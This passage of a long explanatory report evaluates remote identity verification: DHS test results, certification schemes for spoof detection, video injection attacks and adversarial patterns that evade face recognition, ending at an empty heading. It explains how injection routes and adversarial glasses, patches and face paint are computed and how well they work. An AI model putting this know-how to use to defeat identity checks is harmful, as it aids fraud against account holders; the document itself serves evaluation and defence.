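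Group differences also appear in complete identity services. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) cites a study of five systems for the US General Services Administration. The median acceptance rate for genuine users, which covers more than the spoof check, was 85 per cent, with significant differences between demographic groups.

### The 2025 rally

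For the rally, DHS tested six active and 12 passive systems and published the results in March 2026. For each measure, it set a minimum standard (the threshold) and a stricter goal. The BPCER threshold was 5 per cent, looser than the 3 per cent benchmark of 2024. The APCER threshold does not appear in the press coverage, but it must have been at least 3.3 per cent, because a system with that rate passed.

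The aliases do not carry over between rounds, so PAD-P9 was ID R&D's product in 2024 but Paravision's in 2025. Paravision's product was the only passive system in 2025 to meet the APCER threshold, with an APCER of 1.7 per cent and a BPCER below 0.5 per cent, and it took 2.3 seconds on average. Eight of the 12 passive systems met the BPCER threshold, so most passive systems were again convenient for genuine users but weak against attacks.

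Among the active systems, PAD-A2 had an APCER of 0 but a BPCER of 6 per cent, one percentage point over the limit. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* identifies it as Identy.io's product. Only PAD-A5 met every threshold, with an APCER of 3.3 per cent, a BPCER of 4.8 per cent and an average check time of 23 seconds. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had met all the thresholds, which identifies PAD-A5 as its product.

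| | 2024 demonstration | 2025 rally |
|---|---|---|
| BPCER limit | 3% | 5% |
| Active systems within the BPCER limit | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Passive systems within the BPCER limit | 9 of 15 | 8 of 12 |
| Active systems that stopped every attack | 2 | 1 |
| Passive systems that stopped every attack | 2 | 0 |

The counts for the rally come from the trade press, and two accounts conflict. Biometric Update first reported that three passive systems met the BPCER goal, but later described Paravision as the only provider to do so. It may have meant only the vendors that had revealed their aliases. A buyer should check these counts and the thresholds against the facility's own results page before relying on them.

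On 30 September 2026, DHS presented a less favourable measure of the same round, based on the attack instrument (the kind of fake face) that succeeded most often. The median system detected only 53 per cent of presentations that used this instrument, according to Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*. An attacker who knew which instrument to choose would therefore have got past a typical system's spoof check almost half the time.

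The median miss rate of 2 per cent in the earlier round was for screens and prints, whereas the 2025 figure is for the most effective attack in the set. The two rounds also had different entrants, so the results do not show that products became worse after 2024.

### Why most alarms come from genuine users

Attacks are usually rare compared with genuine logins, so even a low BPCER can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that a bank handles 100,000 sessions, of which 100 are attacks. With an APCER of 1.7 per cent, about two attacks get through and 98 trigger an alarm. With a BPCER of 0.5 per cent, the system also rejects about 500 of the 99,900 genuine sessions. About one in six of the roughly 598 alarms is therefore a real attack.

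If *a* is the share of sessions that are attacks, the share of alarms that are real attacks is

$$\frac{a\,(1-\text{APCER})}{a\,(1-\text{APCER}) + (1-a)\,\text{BPCER}}$$

The next table applies this calculation to the three systems from the rally, assuming 100 attacks in 100,000 sessions for each. For PAD-P9, it uses the upper limit of 0.5 per cent for BPCER.

| System | Attacks let through | Genuine users rejected | Alarms that are real attacks |
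|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-P9 (passive, Paravision) | about 2 | about 500 | 1 in 6 |
| PAD-A5 (active, Idemia) | about 3 | about 4,800 | 1 in 51 |
| PAD-A2 (active, Identy.io) | 0 | about 6,000 | 1 in 61 |

Compared with PAD-P9, PAD-A2 would stop two more attacks and turn away about 5,500 more genuine users. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a successful fraud and a rejected customer each cost. The comparison favours the passive system, because staff did not help the volunteers who used the active ones.

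The attack rate matters as much as the choice of system. With PAD-P9's error rates and 1,000 attacks in 100,000 sessions, two alarms in three would be real. With ten attacks, about one in 50 would be. A bank that is rarely attacked and treats every alarm as proof of fraud will accuse mostly honest customers.

Most services let a rejected customer try again. A second attempt would reduce the 500 rejected customers to two or three if false rejections were random, but the experiment by Howard and colleagues suggests that more would remain, because a customer with an unsuitable phone in a dark room is likely to fail again. Attackers can retry too, and at an APCER of 1.7 per cent, ten independent attempts give an attacker a 16 per cent chance of passing the spoof check at least once, though the fake face must still match the victim.

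The spoof check is also only one of three steps in opening an account. In the 2025 rally, the median success rate for genuine users was 99 per cent for face matching, 96 per cent for the spoof check and 79 per cent for document validation. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 75 per cent, which agrees with DHS's estimate that one genuine user in four failed to complete the process. Most of the failures come from the document check, so a better spoof detector would do little to reduce the total.

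The 2024 results for complete systems were worse. DHS evaluated 3,024 combinations of document, matching and spoof-detection products. According to SAIC, which promotes independent testing as a service, the median combination accepted only 46 per cent of genuine users, and fewer than 1 per cent of combinations met the targets for both security and convenience. Arun Vemury of DHS said that only 5 per cent accepted at least 90 per cent of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*. Good combinations existed, but a buyer who chose the three products without testing them together was unlikely to find one.

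### The extension to deepfakes

On 21 September 2026, DHS announced a second rally, RIVR-2, and said it would extend its tests to AI-generated identity documents and deepfakes (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). A deepfake is an image or video in which AI software has created or altered a person's face. The main rally will continue to test active and passive PAD, and DHS plans to update the attack instruments regularly. Regular updates would make it harder for vendors to tune their products to a known set of fakes, but also harder to compare results from different rounds.

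Deepfake detection has its own experimental series, RIVR-X. DHS will ask each participating vendor for 1,000 deepfake images that its own detector catches but that other detectors may miss, and is seeking more from other organisations. It wants to learn which methods of making deepfakes are hardest to detect and whether a detector that works on one method also works on others. The useful results will be each detector's scores on images from other contributors, since vendors submit images that their own detectors already catch.

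Applications for the PAD and deepfake tests are due to open in December 2026 and testing will extend into 2027, so results are unlikely before then. *US Homeland Security seeks tools to verify AI-generated digital twins*, a Biometric Update article on a DHS research proposal from November 2026, still described the deepfake evaluation as expanding. DHS plans to publish company names with the results by default from the third rally on, while vendors in RIVR-2 may remain anonymous.

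The published design of RIVR-X mainly tests whether software can recognise a deepfake image, so even a high score would not show that a product can tell a genuine camera feed from an injected one.

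## Laboratory certification against fake faces and injected video

NIST and DHS test only the products that vendors enter in a particular round. At other times, a vendor can hire a private laboratory to attack its product, and many vendors advertise the resulting letter or certificate. Most of these tests apply ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection (PAD). In the main schemes, the laboratory makes up to 150 attempts with each type of fake face. Even if none succeeds, the true miss rate for that type could still be about 2 per cent, and the miss rate for types the laboratory didn't try remains unknown. These tests also don't cover injected video, for which Europe has had a separate test specification since 2024.

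### What ISO/IEC 30107-3 leaves to the laboratory

According to ISO (2023), the standard contains methods for assessing PAD, rules for reporting the results and a classification of known attacks. Laboratories calculate error rates separately for each attack type. They can test the spoof detector alone, the capture equipment that contains it, or the complete system, as described in the previous edition, ISO's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2017). A test of the complete system usually gives a lower error rate, because a fake also has to match the victim.

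The standard has no pass mark. The laboratory, or the organisation that runs the certification scheme, decides which fakes to use, how many attempts to make and how many successes to allow. According to *PAD Testing* (2022), a guide from the US testing laboratory iBeta, no product can therefore be "ISO certified". NIST, which oversees the accreditation of US laboratories, forbids iBeta and its clients from making that claim. iBeta can only confirm that it tested a product in the way the standard describes.

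Vendors also advertise "ISO 30107-3 Level 2", but the standard has no levels, according to VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*. The levels come from iBeta's own programme, and other laboratories use the same names for their own tests. For example, the Australian laboratory BixeLab tested one company's software to its own Level 2, according to Biometric Update's *Neurotechnology passes BixeLab’s Level 2 PAD test for face biometrics*. Level 2 letters from different laboratories may therefore have involved different attacks.

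### iBeta's levels

iBeta separates its levels mainly by the cost of the fake and the skill needed to make it. The table gives its 2022 rules for testing a spoof detector alone, which may have changed since.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical fakes | Photos, paper masks, short videos on a screen | Silicone, latex or resin masks, 3D animation |
| Material cost per attack type | Up to $30 | Up to $300 |
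| Attack types | 6 | 5 |
| Test subjects | 10 | 10 |
| Attempts per attack type | 150 | 150 |
| Attempts in total | 900 | 750 |
| Successful attacks allowed | None | 1% |

iBeta's clients can't choose the attacks and must pass Level 1 before attempting Level 2. For a complete system, iBeta uses six subjects and makes only 60 attempts per attack type.

The 1 per cent limit at Level 2 could apply to each attack type or to the total. If it applies to each type, a detector passes with one successful attack in 150 attempts and fails with two. If it applies to the total, a detector passes with seven successful attacks in 750 attempts, even if all seven used the same type of mask. That mask would then have fooled the detector in nearly 5 per cent of attempts.

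iBeta's tables include no limit on how many genuine users a product may reject, although its testers do measure this. In one Level 2 test, they alternated one genuine presentation with three attacks, according to ID R&D's *iBeta Tested Liveness Detection*, a vendor's account of its own result. On each of two devices, they made 150 attacks and 50 genuine presentations per attack type, and none of the 1,500 attacks succeeded. A buyer needs the BPCER from the same test and should check that the vendor sells the product with the same threshold.

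*iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a Biometric Update post sponsored by iBeta, describes the Level 3 test that the laboratory added in 2025. Testers use custom-made, hyper-realistic masks and props that imitate the movements an active check requires. They have more time and money than at the lower levels, and they adjust the lighting to suit the attack. At all three levels, a company may retry twice if it fails the preliminary review and once if it fails the test itself.

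### The FIDO certificate for face verification

The FIDO Alliance is an industry association that develops ways to log in without passwords. It also certifies software for opening accounts remotely, which compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document. Under its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), an accredited laboratory enrols 15 people and makes one fake of each person for each of 14 attack types, 210 in all. It tries each fake ten times, which gives 150 attempts per attack type and 2,100 in total. To pass, a product may let through at most 10 of the 150 attempts for each attack type (7 per cent) and at most 84 of the 2,100 overall (4 per cent).

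Six of the attack types are Level A fakes, which an unskilled person can prepare within a day, such as a printed photo or a photo on a phone. The other eight are Level B fakes, which take up to a week and some skill, such as paper masks and videos of a face that moves and blinks. The laboratory must tailor four of the eight to the product. iBeta's 2022 guide compares Level B with its own Level 2 and gives latex masks as an example. However, the 2025 requirements list silicone and theatrical masks under Level C, which the certification test does not include, so a FIDO certificate does not show that a product can detect silicone masks.

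Some of the rules favour the vendor. The laboratory sends the vendor the recipes and materials for the fakes well before the test, whereas NIST planned to keep its attack types secret. If the system doesn't respond to a fake, the laboratory counts the attack as stopped, as in the DHS tests. If at least three fakes made of one material get no response, the laboratory may skip the rest and record an error rate of zero for that material. But the vendor has to use one threshold for the whole test, and the certificate also limits how often the system can reject genuine users.

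FIDO allows each type of attack to succeed in at most 7 per cent of tries, and a live service must stop a user after five tries. At that maximum rate, an attacker with five independent tries would get in about 30 per cent of the time.

Products can do much better than the pass mark. FIDO Alliance (2024) certified iProov's Dynamic Liveness after Ingenium Biometrics, the accredited laboratory, recorded an attack success rate of 0.00 per cent. The product achieved this while rejecting only 0.14 per cent of genuine users. The certificate runs from July 2024 to January 2028, and attackers' tools are likely to change a lot in that time.

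### What a clean pass proves

Suppose that a certain type of fake succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of no success in 150 attempts is then (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰. To find the highest *p* that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence, one sets this chance to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{150} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/150} \approx 0.0198$$

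A clean result in 150 attempts therefore still allows a true miss rate of up to about 2 per cent. If the rate were any higher, the laboratory would get a clean result less than one time in 20. The "rule of 3", a common shortcut, gives the same limit by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. For its error rates on genuine users, the FIDO Alliance accepts 80 per cent confidence and divides 1.61 by the number of attempts. By that standard, the limit for 150 clean attempts would be 1.1 per cent.

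The same formula gives the chance that a product with a known weakness will pass. The next table assumes that the product is weak against one attack type and that the laboratory allows no successful attacks. The last column includes the single retest that iBeta allows, assuming the product is unchanged.

| True miss rate for the attack type | Clean result in 150 attempts | Clean result in the test or the retest |
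|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 47% | 72% |
| 1% | 22% | 39% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% |

So a product that misses one attack in a hundred would pass more than a third of the time if its vendor used the retest. In practice, the vendor would probably try to fix the weakness before retesting, perhaps only for the fake that got through.

Attempts in a real test are not fully independent. FIDO's 150 attempts use only 15 fakes, each tried ten times. If a detector always produced the same result for the same fake, the laboratory would have only 15 independent results, and the upper limit would rise from 2 per cent to 18 per cent. The right figure is somewhere between the two, because the angle and light vary between attempts while the quality of each fake stays the same.

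With no successes in 2,100 attempts, combining the 14 attack types lowers the upper limit on the success rate to about 0.14 per cent. This limit applies only to an attacker who uses all 14 types equally often, rather than whichever works best.

No calculation can extend a laboratory's results to fakes it did not use. In Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking, BixeLab offers guidance on interpretation*, BixeLab similarly says that each of its Level 3 results holds only for the fakes, procedure and implementation tested.

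### Why open tests look worse

Certificates typically report few or no successful attacks, while the median system in the 2025 DHS rally caught only 53 per cent of presentations of the most successful kind of fake. Part of the difference is due to selection, because buyers hear about the products that passed, whereas DHS publishes results for every system in a round, even if under an alias. FIDO's laboratories may give a report only to the vendor and FIDO, and only the vendor may share it further.

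Results also depend on which attacks are tested. ID R&D's product stopped all 1,500 of iBeta's attacks, but in the NIST test the company's algorithm missed 42 per cent of attacks of two undisclosed types. The results do not contradict each other, since the software versions and thresholds may have differed, but someone who had read only iBeta's letter would not have expected the NIST result.

A certificate rules out very weak products. One system in the 2024 DHS demonstration missed 88 per cent of screen and print attacks, and such a product would almost certainly fail both iBeta's Level 1 and the FIDO test.

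### How injected video gets past the camera

None of the laboratory tests described so far covers injection attacks, which bypass the camera. The FIDO Alliance requires only that the vendor document its protections against injection and that the laboratory check the documents. It has said that future versions of its requirements may include testing with actual injection attacks. Until then, a FIDO certificate that reports no successful attacks is not evidence that the system resists injected video.

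Carta (2025) explains in *Injection attack* that attackers inject video because good spoof detectors easily recognise a screen held up to the camera, while an injected video involves no screen and loses little or no quality. Kévin Carta edited the European test specification, CEN/TS 18099, and directs CLR Labs, a French laboratory that tests products against it. The specification separates the injection method, or the route into the system, from the injected content.

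| | Injection method | Injected content |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | A false camera that the application takes for a real one; software that imitates a phone; replacement of a real camera's pictures on their way to the recognition software | A stolen recording; a recording with a swapped or animated face; a wholly synthetic face |
| Defences | Checks on the device, the camera, the application and the session | Detection of replayed video, image analysis, random challenges |

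An attacker can send any content through a working injection method, so a defence that blocks the method also stops a perfect deepfake. A deepfake detector, however, may accept a stolen recording of the real customer, because nothing in the picture is artificial. This weakness seems to matter in practice. According to Biometric Update's *Persona earns High-level IAD certification under European biometric standard*, the identity company Persona and the University at Buffalo found that injected videos more often show a real face than an AI-generated one, and that most attackers use basic virtual cameras. Persona sells injection detection, and other organisations would need to check whether their own attackers behave the same way.

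### Defences and their limits

Checks on the device look for signs that the application is running on a real, unmodified phone with its own camera, as well as for changes to the application's code and inconsistencies in the session data. Some injection methods are already fairly easy to stop. Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) quotes Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometrics as saying that emulators, which imitate a phone in software, "mostly don't work" against injection detection.

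These checks can fail because the attacker often owns the phone and may be able to falsify what it reports. A signature from the camera itself would be harder to forge. But experts at the European Association for Biometrics thought camera signatures were unlikely to become mandatory soon, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Many webcams and built-in cameras still lack this protection.

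A random challenge may flash colours on the screen in an unpredictable order, or ask the customer to say a phrase or turn their head. A recording made earlier will not contain the right response, so the attacker has to generate one in real time. Stephanie Schuckers of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte described a version where the phone shows random shapes and the software looks for their reflections in the customer's eyes. An attacker using a deepfake would have to reproduce each reflection at the right moment without knowing which shape came next.

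Whether an attacker can use a swapped face to pass a challenge, such as a prompt to move, depends on the tools available. Schuckers' laboratory compared face-swapping applications, and one produced a face that matched the target person in every frame. Another looked convincing at a glance but could not follow the user's movements, and none of its frames matched. The FIDO Alliance expects challenges to help mainly against less sophisticated attackers. Challenges can also lead systems to reject more genuine users, as happened in the 2024 DHS tests.

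Image analysis checks for signs that a picture was edited or generated, and for recordings the service has received before. How well it detects deepfakes depends on the examples used to train it. Schuckers said most of the fakes in public benchmark datasets did not match the person they were meant to imitate. A face recognition system would have rejected those fakes anyway, so a detector's score on them is weak evidence of how well it detects the more dangerous fakes that do match.

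### How CEN/TS 18099 rates an attack

The European Committee for Standardization published CEN/TS 18099 in November 2024. The Swedish edition of the revised version, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, dates from February 2026. In the identification phase, testers look for any attack that gets through. In the exploitation phase, they try to reproduce it, since an attack that worked once by luck may be of little use to a criminal. They then rate the effort the attack required.

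An attack's rating is the sum of points for factors such as the time and expertise it needs. A product can apply for the Basic, Substantial or High level, and at each level it must resist attacks worth up to a set number of points. David Yambay of iBeta believed the ceiling was 39 points for Substantial and 49 for High, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), another post sponsored by the laboratory. With those ceilings, an attack worth 45 points would count against a product at High but not at Substantial. An attack's points can also fall over time. If a new tool lets an amateur do what once took an expert, the same attack might drop from 45 points to 35. It would then fall within the Substantial ceiling, but a Substantial certificate issued before the change would not be good evidence that the product resists it.

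The zero-failures calculation does not apply to injection attack tests. Andrew Hughes of the vendor FaceTec explained in Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* that PAD testers estimate a rate from many attempts, whereas computer security testers check only whether they got in. A pass under CEN/TS 18099 means that particular testers did not find a usable way in during the time they had, so how much it proves depends on their skill and on that time. Carta himself warns that no system is invulnerable.

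The specification also requires laboratories to check that the product still accepts genuine users. It does not cover cryptographic parts such as secure elements, the protected chips that can hold signing keys. If a product relies on signatures from such a chip, buyers need separate evidence that the chip is secure. iBeta gives a product credit for any defence that stops the attack, even if the dedicated injection detector missed it. This is reasonable for judging the complete service, but the result may not apply to a customer who installs the detector without the other defences.

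### Results from 2025 and 2026

Several companies announced results against the specification in 2026. The table combines results from Biometric Update's *IAD vendors turn to standards testing as biometric injection attacks grow*, Burt's (2026) *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* and the report on Persona.

| Company | Laboratory | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
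| Persona (Android software) | CLR Cert, the certification body of CLR Labs | High |
| Veridas | CLR Labs | High |
| Innovatrics | CLR Labs | High |
| ShareID | CLR Labs | High |
| HyperVerge | BixeLab | Level 2 |
| Idemia Public Security | BixeLab | Blocked all attacks |
| Advance.AI | BixeLab | Tested, no level reported |

Persona's result is the most informative. The testers used at least 15 types of injected content, including deepfakes, synthetic faces and spliced video clips. They injected this content in at least three ways, all using a phone with altered system software. The certificate covers Persona's Android software, so a bank whose customers log in from a web browser or an iPhone would need a separate result. Biometric Update's round-up of the other results doesn't give the platform or the number of attacks.

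In 2025, FaceTec announced that it had passed "Level 5" injection tests at both Ingenium and BixeLab. CEN/TS 18099 has only three levels, so "Level 5" comes from another scale. FaceTec's own press release is weaker evidence than a laboratory report that lists the attacks.

Vendors usually commission and pay for the tests of their own products. iBeta refers to the companies it tests as clients and charges for the hours of testing before a failure. The published accounts of these injection results list no outside funder. The people who write the rules also have commercial interests in them. Carta directs the laboratory behind four of the results in the table, and Hughes, who sits on the committee for the coming international standard, works for a vendor. None of this invalidates the results, and experts' roles are bound to overlap in a small field. But nobody has yet published an open comparison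 in which the same testers attack many products by injection and report the failures too, as NIST and DHS have done for fake faces.

### The European deadline and the ISO standard

Demand for these tests comes largely from European law. Qualified trust service providers are companies whose electronic signatures and certificates have special legal status in the EU, and they must verify their customers' identities. The specification ETSI TS 119 461 sets out how. Singal (2026) reports in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* that providers have until the end of 2026 to obtain test results for presentation attacks, injection attacks and face-matching accuracy. For presentation attacks, ETSI chose ISO/IEC 19989-3 over ISO/IEC 30107-3 because the latter leaves key rules to the laboratory.

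For the stricter "Extended" level of identity proofing, injection tests have to meet the High level of CEN/TS 18099. Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* reports that onboarding for the EU's new digital identity wallets also requires High-level certification. The title refers to an earlier deadline, 21 May 2026, for providers to align with the revised EU regulation on electronic identity. Qoobiss, a Romanian vendor preparing for the tests, states that providers will have to repeat them at least every two years. Repeating the tests makes sense because an attack's rating falls as tools improve, and the interval is shorter than the three and a half years of iProov's FIDO certificate.

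An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is still in development. Committee members voted to start it in December 2024, with CEN/TS 18099 as the first draft. A joint group of biometrics and information security experts is writing it. In 2025 Hughes expected the work to take about three years and hoped for a stable draft by January 2026. But in July 2026, experts were still discussing a minimum list of injection methods and how to weight attack effort. iBeta expects publication in 2027. Providers facing the end-2026 deadline will have to use the European specification, and may later need new tests if the international standard differs.

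### What fraud records can and cannot show

iBeta's Yambay calls a fraud in Hong Kong a turning point. Police there reported in early 2024 that an employee of a multinational company had transferred about US$25 million after a video conference in which the other participants were deepfakes. The false video presumably replaced a camera picture in the call, as in an injection attack. However, it deceived a person, not a face recognition system, so the case does not show how often injected video gets past a bank's spoof check.

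Industry statistics don't settle that question either. Carta cites increases in injection attacks of 200 per cent in 2023, according to the research firm Gartner, and 783 per cent in 2024, according to iProov. Qoobiss gives 741 per cent for a single year. None of these percentages comes with the starting number of attacks, and a 780 per cent increase could mean a rise from 10 attacks to 88. A vendor that gains customers or improves its detector will also count more attacks, even if criminals are no more active.

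Forecasts of injection attacks are also uncertain. Biometric Update has published two different figures from the same 2026 market report, which it produced with the research firm Goode Intelligence. One article gives just over 300 million attacks in 2028, after annual growth of 57 per cent, and another gives a total of more than 4 billion by 2028. At that growth rate, attacks in all years through 2028 would add up to only about 830 million, so including earlier years does not explain the gap. The two figures may count different things.

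Even accurate counts would cover only detected attacks. If an injected video passes every check and nobody complains, the service records a genuine customer. The share of attacks that succeed is therefore unknown outside the laboratory. A bank could estimate part of it by tracing confirmed frauds back to the login or account opening, but only if it had kept enough session data to tell an injected video from a stolen password.

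## Adversarial patterns worn on or near the face

The laboratory tests in the previous section use fake faces or false video. An attacker can also show their own live face to a genuine camera while wearing an adversarial pattern, which is computed to mislead the recognition model. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, such patterns hid volunteers from research models at rates ranging from a fifth of photo comparisons to nearly every video frame. They hid volunteers from one commercial camera in about half of the trials. Those experiments tested only evasion, and the physical results on impersonation are older and vary widely from one pair of people to another. Several defences exist, but researchers have tested many of them only on image classifiers or object detectors, and an attacker who knows how a defence works can often bypass it.

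### The printed glasses of 2016

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed coloured patterns on glossy paper and stuck them to the front of ordinary glasses. Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with a neutral expression. The attack was white-box, so the team could use the internals of the two models it attacked. One model was trained to identify 10 people and the other 143, and the wearers were among them in both cases. The success rates do not carry over directly to a bank's system, which compares embeddings instead of choosing from a fixed list of people.

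In the evasion tests, the models misidentified the wearers in 80 to 100 per cent of pictures. One wearer needed larger frames to evade the smaller model, covering 10 per cent of the picture instead of about 6. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate glasses with him because he was the only person wearing them in its training pictures.

Impersonation was less reliable. Each wearer tried to pass as one randomly chosen person on each model. Four of the six attempts worked in at least 88 per cent of pictures, but the other two worked in about 16 per cent. When the researchers required a minimum confidence score for a match, the first four attempts still worked in 48 to 100 per cent of pictures, but the other two never worked.

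The team had also altered digital pictures directly. When the attack could alter any part of the face, it always succeeded, and it changed each pixel by only 1.7 on average. Printing and scanning a pattern changed its pixels by 22.9 on average, which would have destroyed such faint changes. Wearable patterns are so visible because they need large changes to survive printing, and the attacker confines these changes to a small area such as a pair of glasses frames.

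### How an attacker computes a pattern

An attacker can treat the pattern as the solution to an optimisation problem. Let *p* be the pattern and *x* a photo of the wearer. The picture *A(x, p, t)* shows the wearer with the pattern under conditions *t*, such as a certain pose and light, and *f* is the network that turns a picture into an embedding. For evasion, the attacker looks for the pattern that solves

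$$\min_p \;\; \underset{x,\,t}{\text{average}}\; \cos\big(f(A(x,p,t)),\, e_{\text{own}}\big) + \lambda R(p)$$

and for impersonation, the pattern that solves

$$\min_p \;\; -\,\underset{x,\,t}{\text{average}}\; \cos\big(f(A(x,p,t)),\, e_{\text{victim}}\big) + \lambda R(p)$$

Here *e* is the reference embedding of the wearer or the victim. The term *R(p)* penalises patterns that a printer cannot reproduce or a camera cannot capture, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

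An adversarial pattern can fit the photos used to compute it and then fail on new ones. *On adversarial patches* (2019) describes printed glasses designed to make an ArcFace model mistake the wearer for someone else. The wearer's similarity to the target was 0.65 on the photos used to compute the pattern but only 0.36 on test photos.

The three-number example from the bank login shows why impersonation is harder than evasion. The customer's reference was (2, 1, 2), the new photo gave (2, 2, 1), and the similarity was 0.89, above the threshold of 0.6. If a pattern moves the photo's embedding to (−1, 2, 2), the similarity to the customer's own reference falls to 4/9, or 0.44, and the system no longer recognises the customer. If the customer wanted to pass as a victim whose reference is (−2, 2, −1), the same pattern would raise the similarity to the victim from −0.11 to 0.44, which is a large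 increase but still below the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.4, the system would instead recognise the customer despite the pattern, and would also accept them as the victim. A strict threshold therefore protects against impersonation but makes evasion easier, so the success rate of an adversarial pattern means little unless the threshold is also given.

### Why transfer decides the risk

An adversarial pattern transfers when it is computed on one model and also works on another. Different models learn from similar photos with similar training methods, so they probably rely on some of the same facial features. A pattern that disturbs those features may work on many models, but one that exploits a quirk of a single model will fail on others.

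*Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) shows how much an attack's success rate can fall when a pattern computed on one model is used against another. The experiment used 400 attacker-victim pairs and added the patterns to digital photos. The next table gives the impersonation success rates for patterns computed on an ArcFace model. The flat patterns resemble a print, and the solid ones also change the shape of the face.

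| Pattern | ArcFace (white-box) | Three other research models | A commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, glasses | 99% | 35–49% | 16% |
| Solid, glasses | 97% | 59–71% | 54% |
| Flat, over the mouth | 98% | 25–29% | 9% |
| Solid, over the mouth | 91% | 22–46% | 50% |

Flat patterns worked almost every time in the white-box tests, but failed in at least five out of six attempts against the commercial service. The solid patterns lost much less of their success rate against the service.

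Transfer matters because an outsider can rarely compute a pattern on the deployed system itself. In digital tests on Face++, a commercial service, Sharif and colleagues needed an average of only 25 to 134 queries for each of four impersonations. However, the service had to recognise just ten people, and it returned the three likeliest names with confidence scores. A login that gives only a yes or no reveals far less, and NIST's limits on failed attempts would stop a long search. The attacker will therefore normally compute the pattern on a freely available model and hope that it transfers. An operator who installs a public model unchanged removes the need for transfer, because the attacker can download the same model.

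### A forehead patch, a phone screen and face paint

In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) tested a single grey patch that different people can wear on the forehead. They computed the patch from the similarity scores of an ArcFace model, then also tried it on FaceNet and SphereFace, which they had not used to compute it. On digital photos from a public dataset, the patch lowered the similarity score below the model's threshold for 81 per cent of pairs of photos of the same person on ArcFace, 86 per cent on FaceNet and 99 per cent on SphereFace.

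Part of that effect comes from covering the forehead with anything. A plain rectangle defeated ArcFace in 2 per cent of pairs and FaceNet in 16 per cent. When Kaznacheev and colleagues pasted in a stranger's forehead, the rates rose to 6 per cent for ArcFace and 68 per cent for FaceNet. So the computed pattern accounts for nearly all of the success on ArcFace, but on FaceNet its success rate is only 18 percentage points higher than that of a stranger's forehead.

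Ten people then wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera, indoors and in daylight, for a minute at a time. ArcFace misidentified them in 63 to 72 per cent of video frames and FaceNet in 92 to 99 per cent. The physical results include no comparison with a plain patch. The paper's list of limitations describes this test as indoor only, which conflicts with the reported daylight results.

A per-frame evasion rate overstates the chance of evading a camera that keeps filming, because a surveillance system may need only one good frame. If recognition had an independent 63 per cent chance of failing on each frame, it would fail on all five frames of a five-frame sequence only 10 per cent of the time. The true figure would be higher because neighbouring frames look alike.

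Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, displayed an adversarial pattern on a phone held near the mouth. They computed it on three research models and then tested it on a commercial face recognition camera whose internals they did not know. For each method, five volunteers each tried five patterns five times, giving 125 trials. The camera failed to name the volunteer correctly in 48 per cent of trials with one version of the pattern and in 56 per cent with another. Three earlier attacks, shown on the same phone, succeeded in 24 to 28 per cent. Leonenkova and colleagues report that a black, white or randomly patterned screen did not prevent recognition, but they give no figures.

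This is the only one of the recent experiments with a success rate on a commercial system. If the trials were independent, a result of 56 per cent would fit a true rate of about 47 to 65 per cent, but the uncertainty is greater because only five faces were tested. The result also comes from a single unnamed camera. For Face++ and for MobileFaceNet, a research model that was not used to compute the patterns, Leonenkova and colleagues report only similarity scores, which do not show how often a login would have failed.

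*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) tests face paint meant to protect people's privacy in public, for instance at protests. The team computed patterns of stripes and chevrons and first tested them on pictures in which an AI image generator had painted the faces. The best pattern cut the average accuracy of ten recognition models to 26 per cent. The team then took 1,120 photos of 20 volunteers, with and without paint, in good, constant light. The models still recognised the wearer in 80 per cent of comparisons with the same pattern, against 99.5 per cent without paint and 95 per cent with a random pattern.

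Several volunteers also said they could not unlock their phones with Face ID while painted. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phones use a very strict threshold, which fits the arithmetic above, but they did not count the failures.

The table keeps the three kinds of evidence apart. All figures are success rates for evasion.

| Pattern | Digital pictures | Real people, research models | Real people, commercial system |
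|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead patch | 69–99% of pairs | 63–99% of frames | Not tested |
| Phone screen | No success rate | No success rate | 48–56% of trials |
| Face paint | 74% of comparisons | 20% of comparisons | Reports from volunteers only |

The face paint results show most clearly how much less effective a pattern can become when it is moved from a computer to a real face. The forehead patch lost less of its effectiveness, but the two experiments used different measures, so a direct comparison would be misleading. In their survey *Face De-Identification*, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) also conclude that patterns computed without accounting for the camera are much less successful when captured under realistic conditions.

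Evasion also helps an attacker only in some settings. It is no use at an office door, where anyone the system doesn't recognise is kept out. It does help against a watchlist or a check for double enrolment. A guard would probably notice a phone held to the mouth or a striped face, as Kaznacheev and colleagues say of their own patch, but no one would be there to notice at an unattended camera.

### Training on adversarial examples

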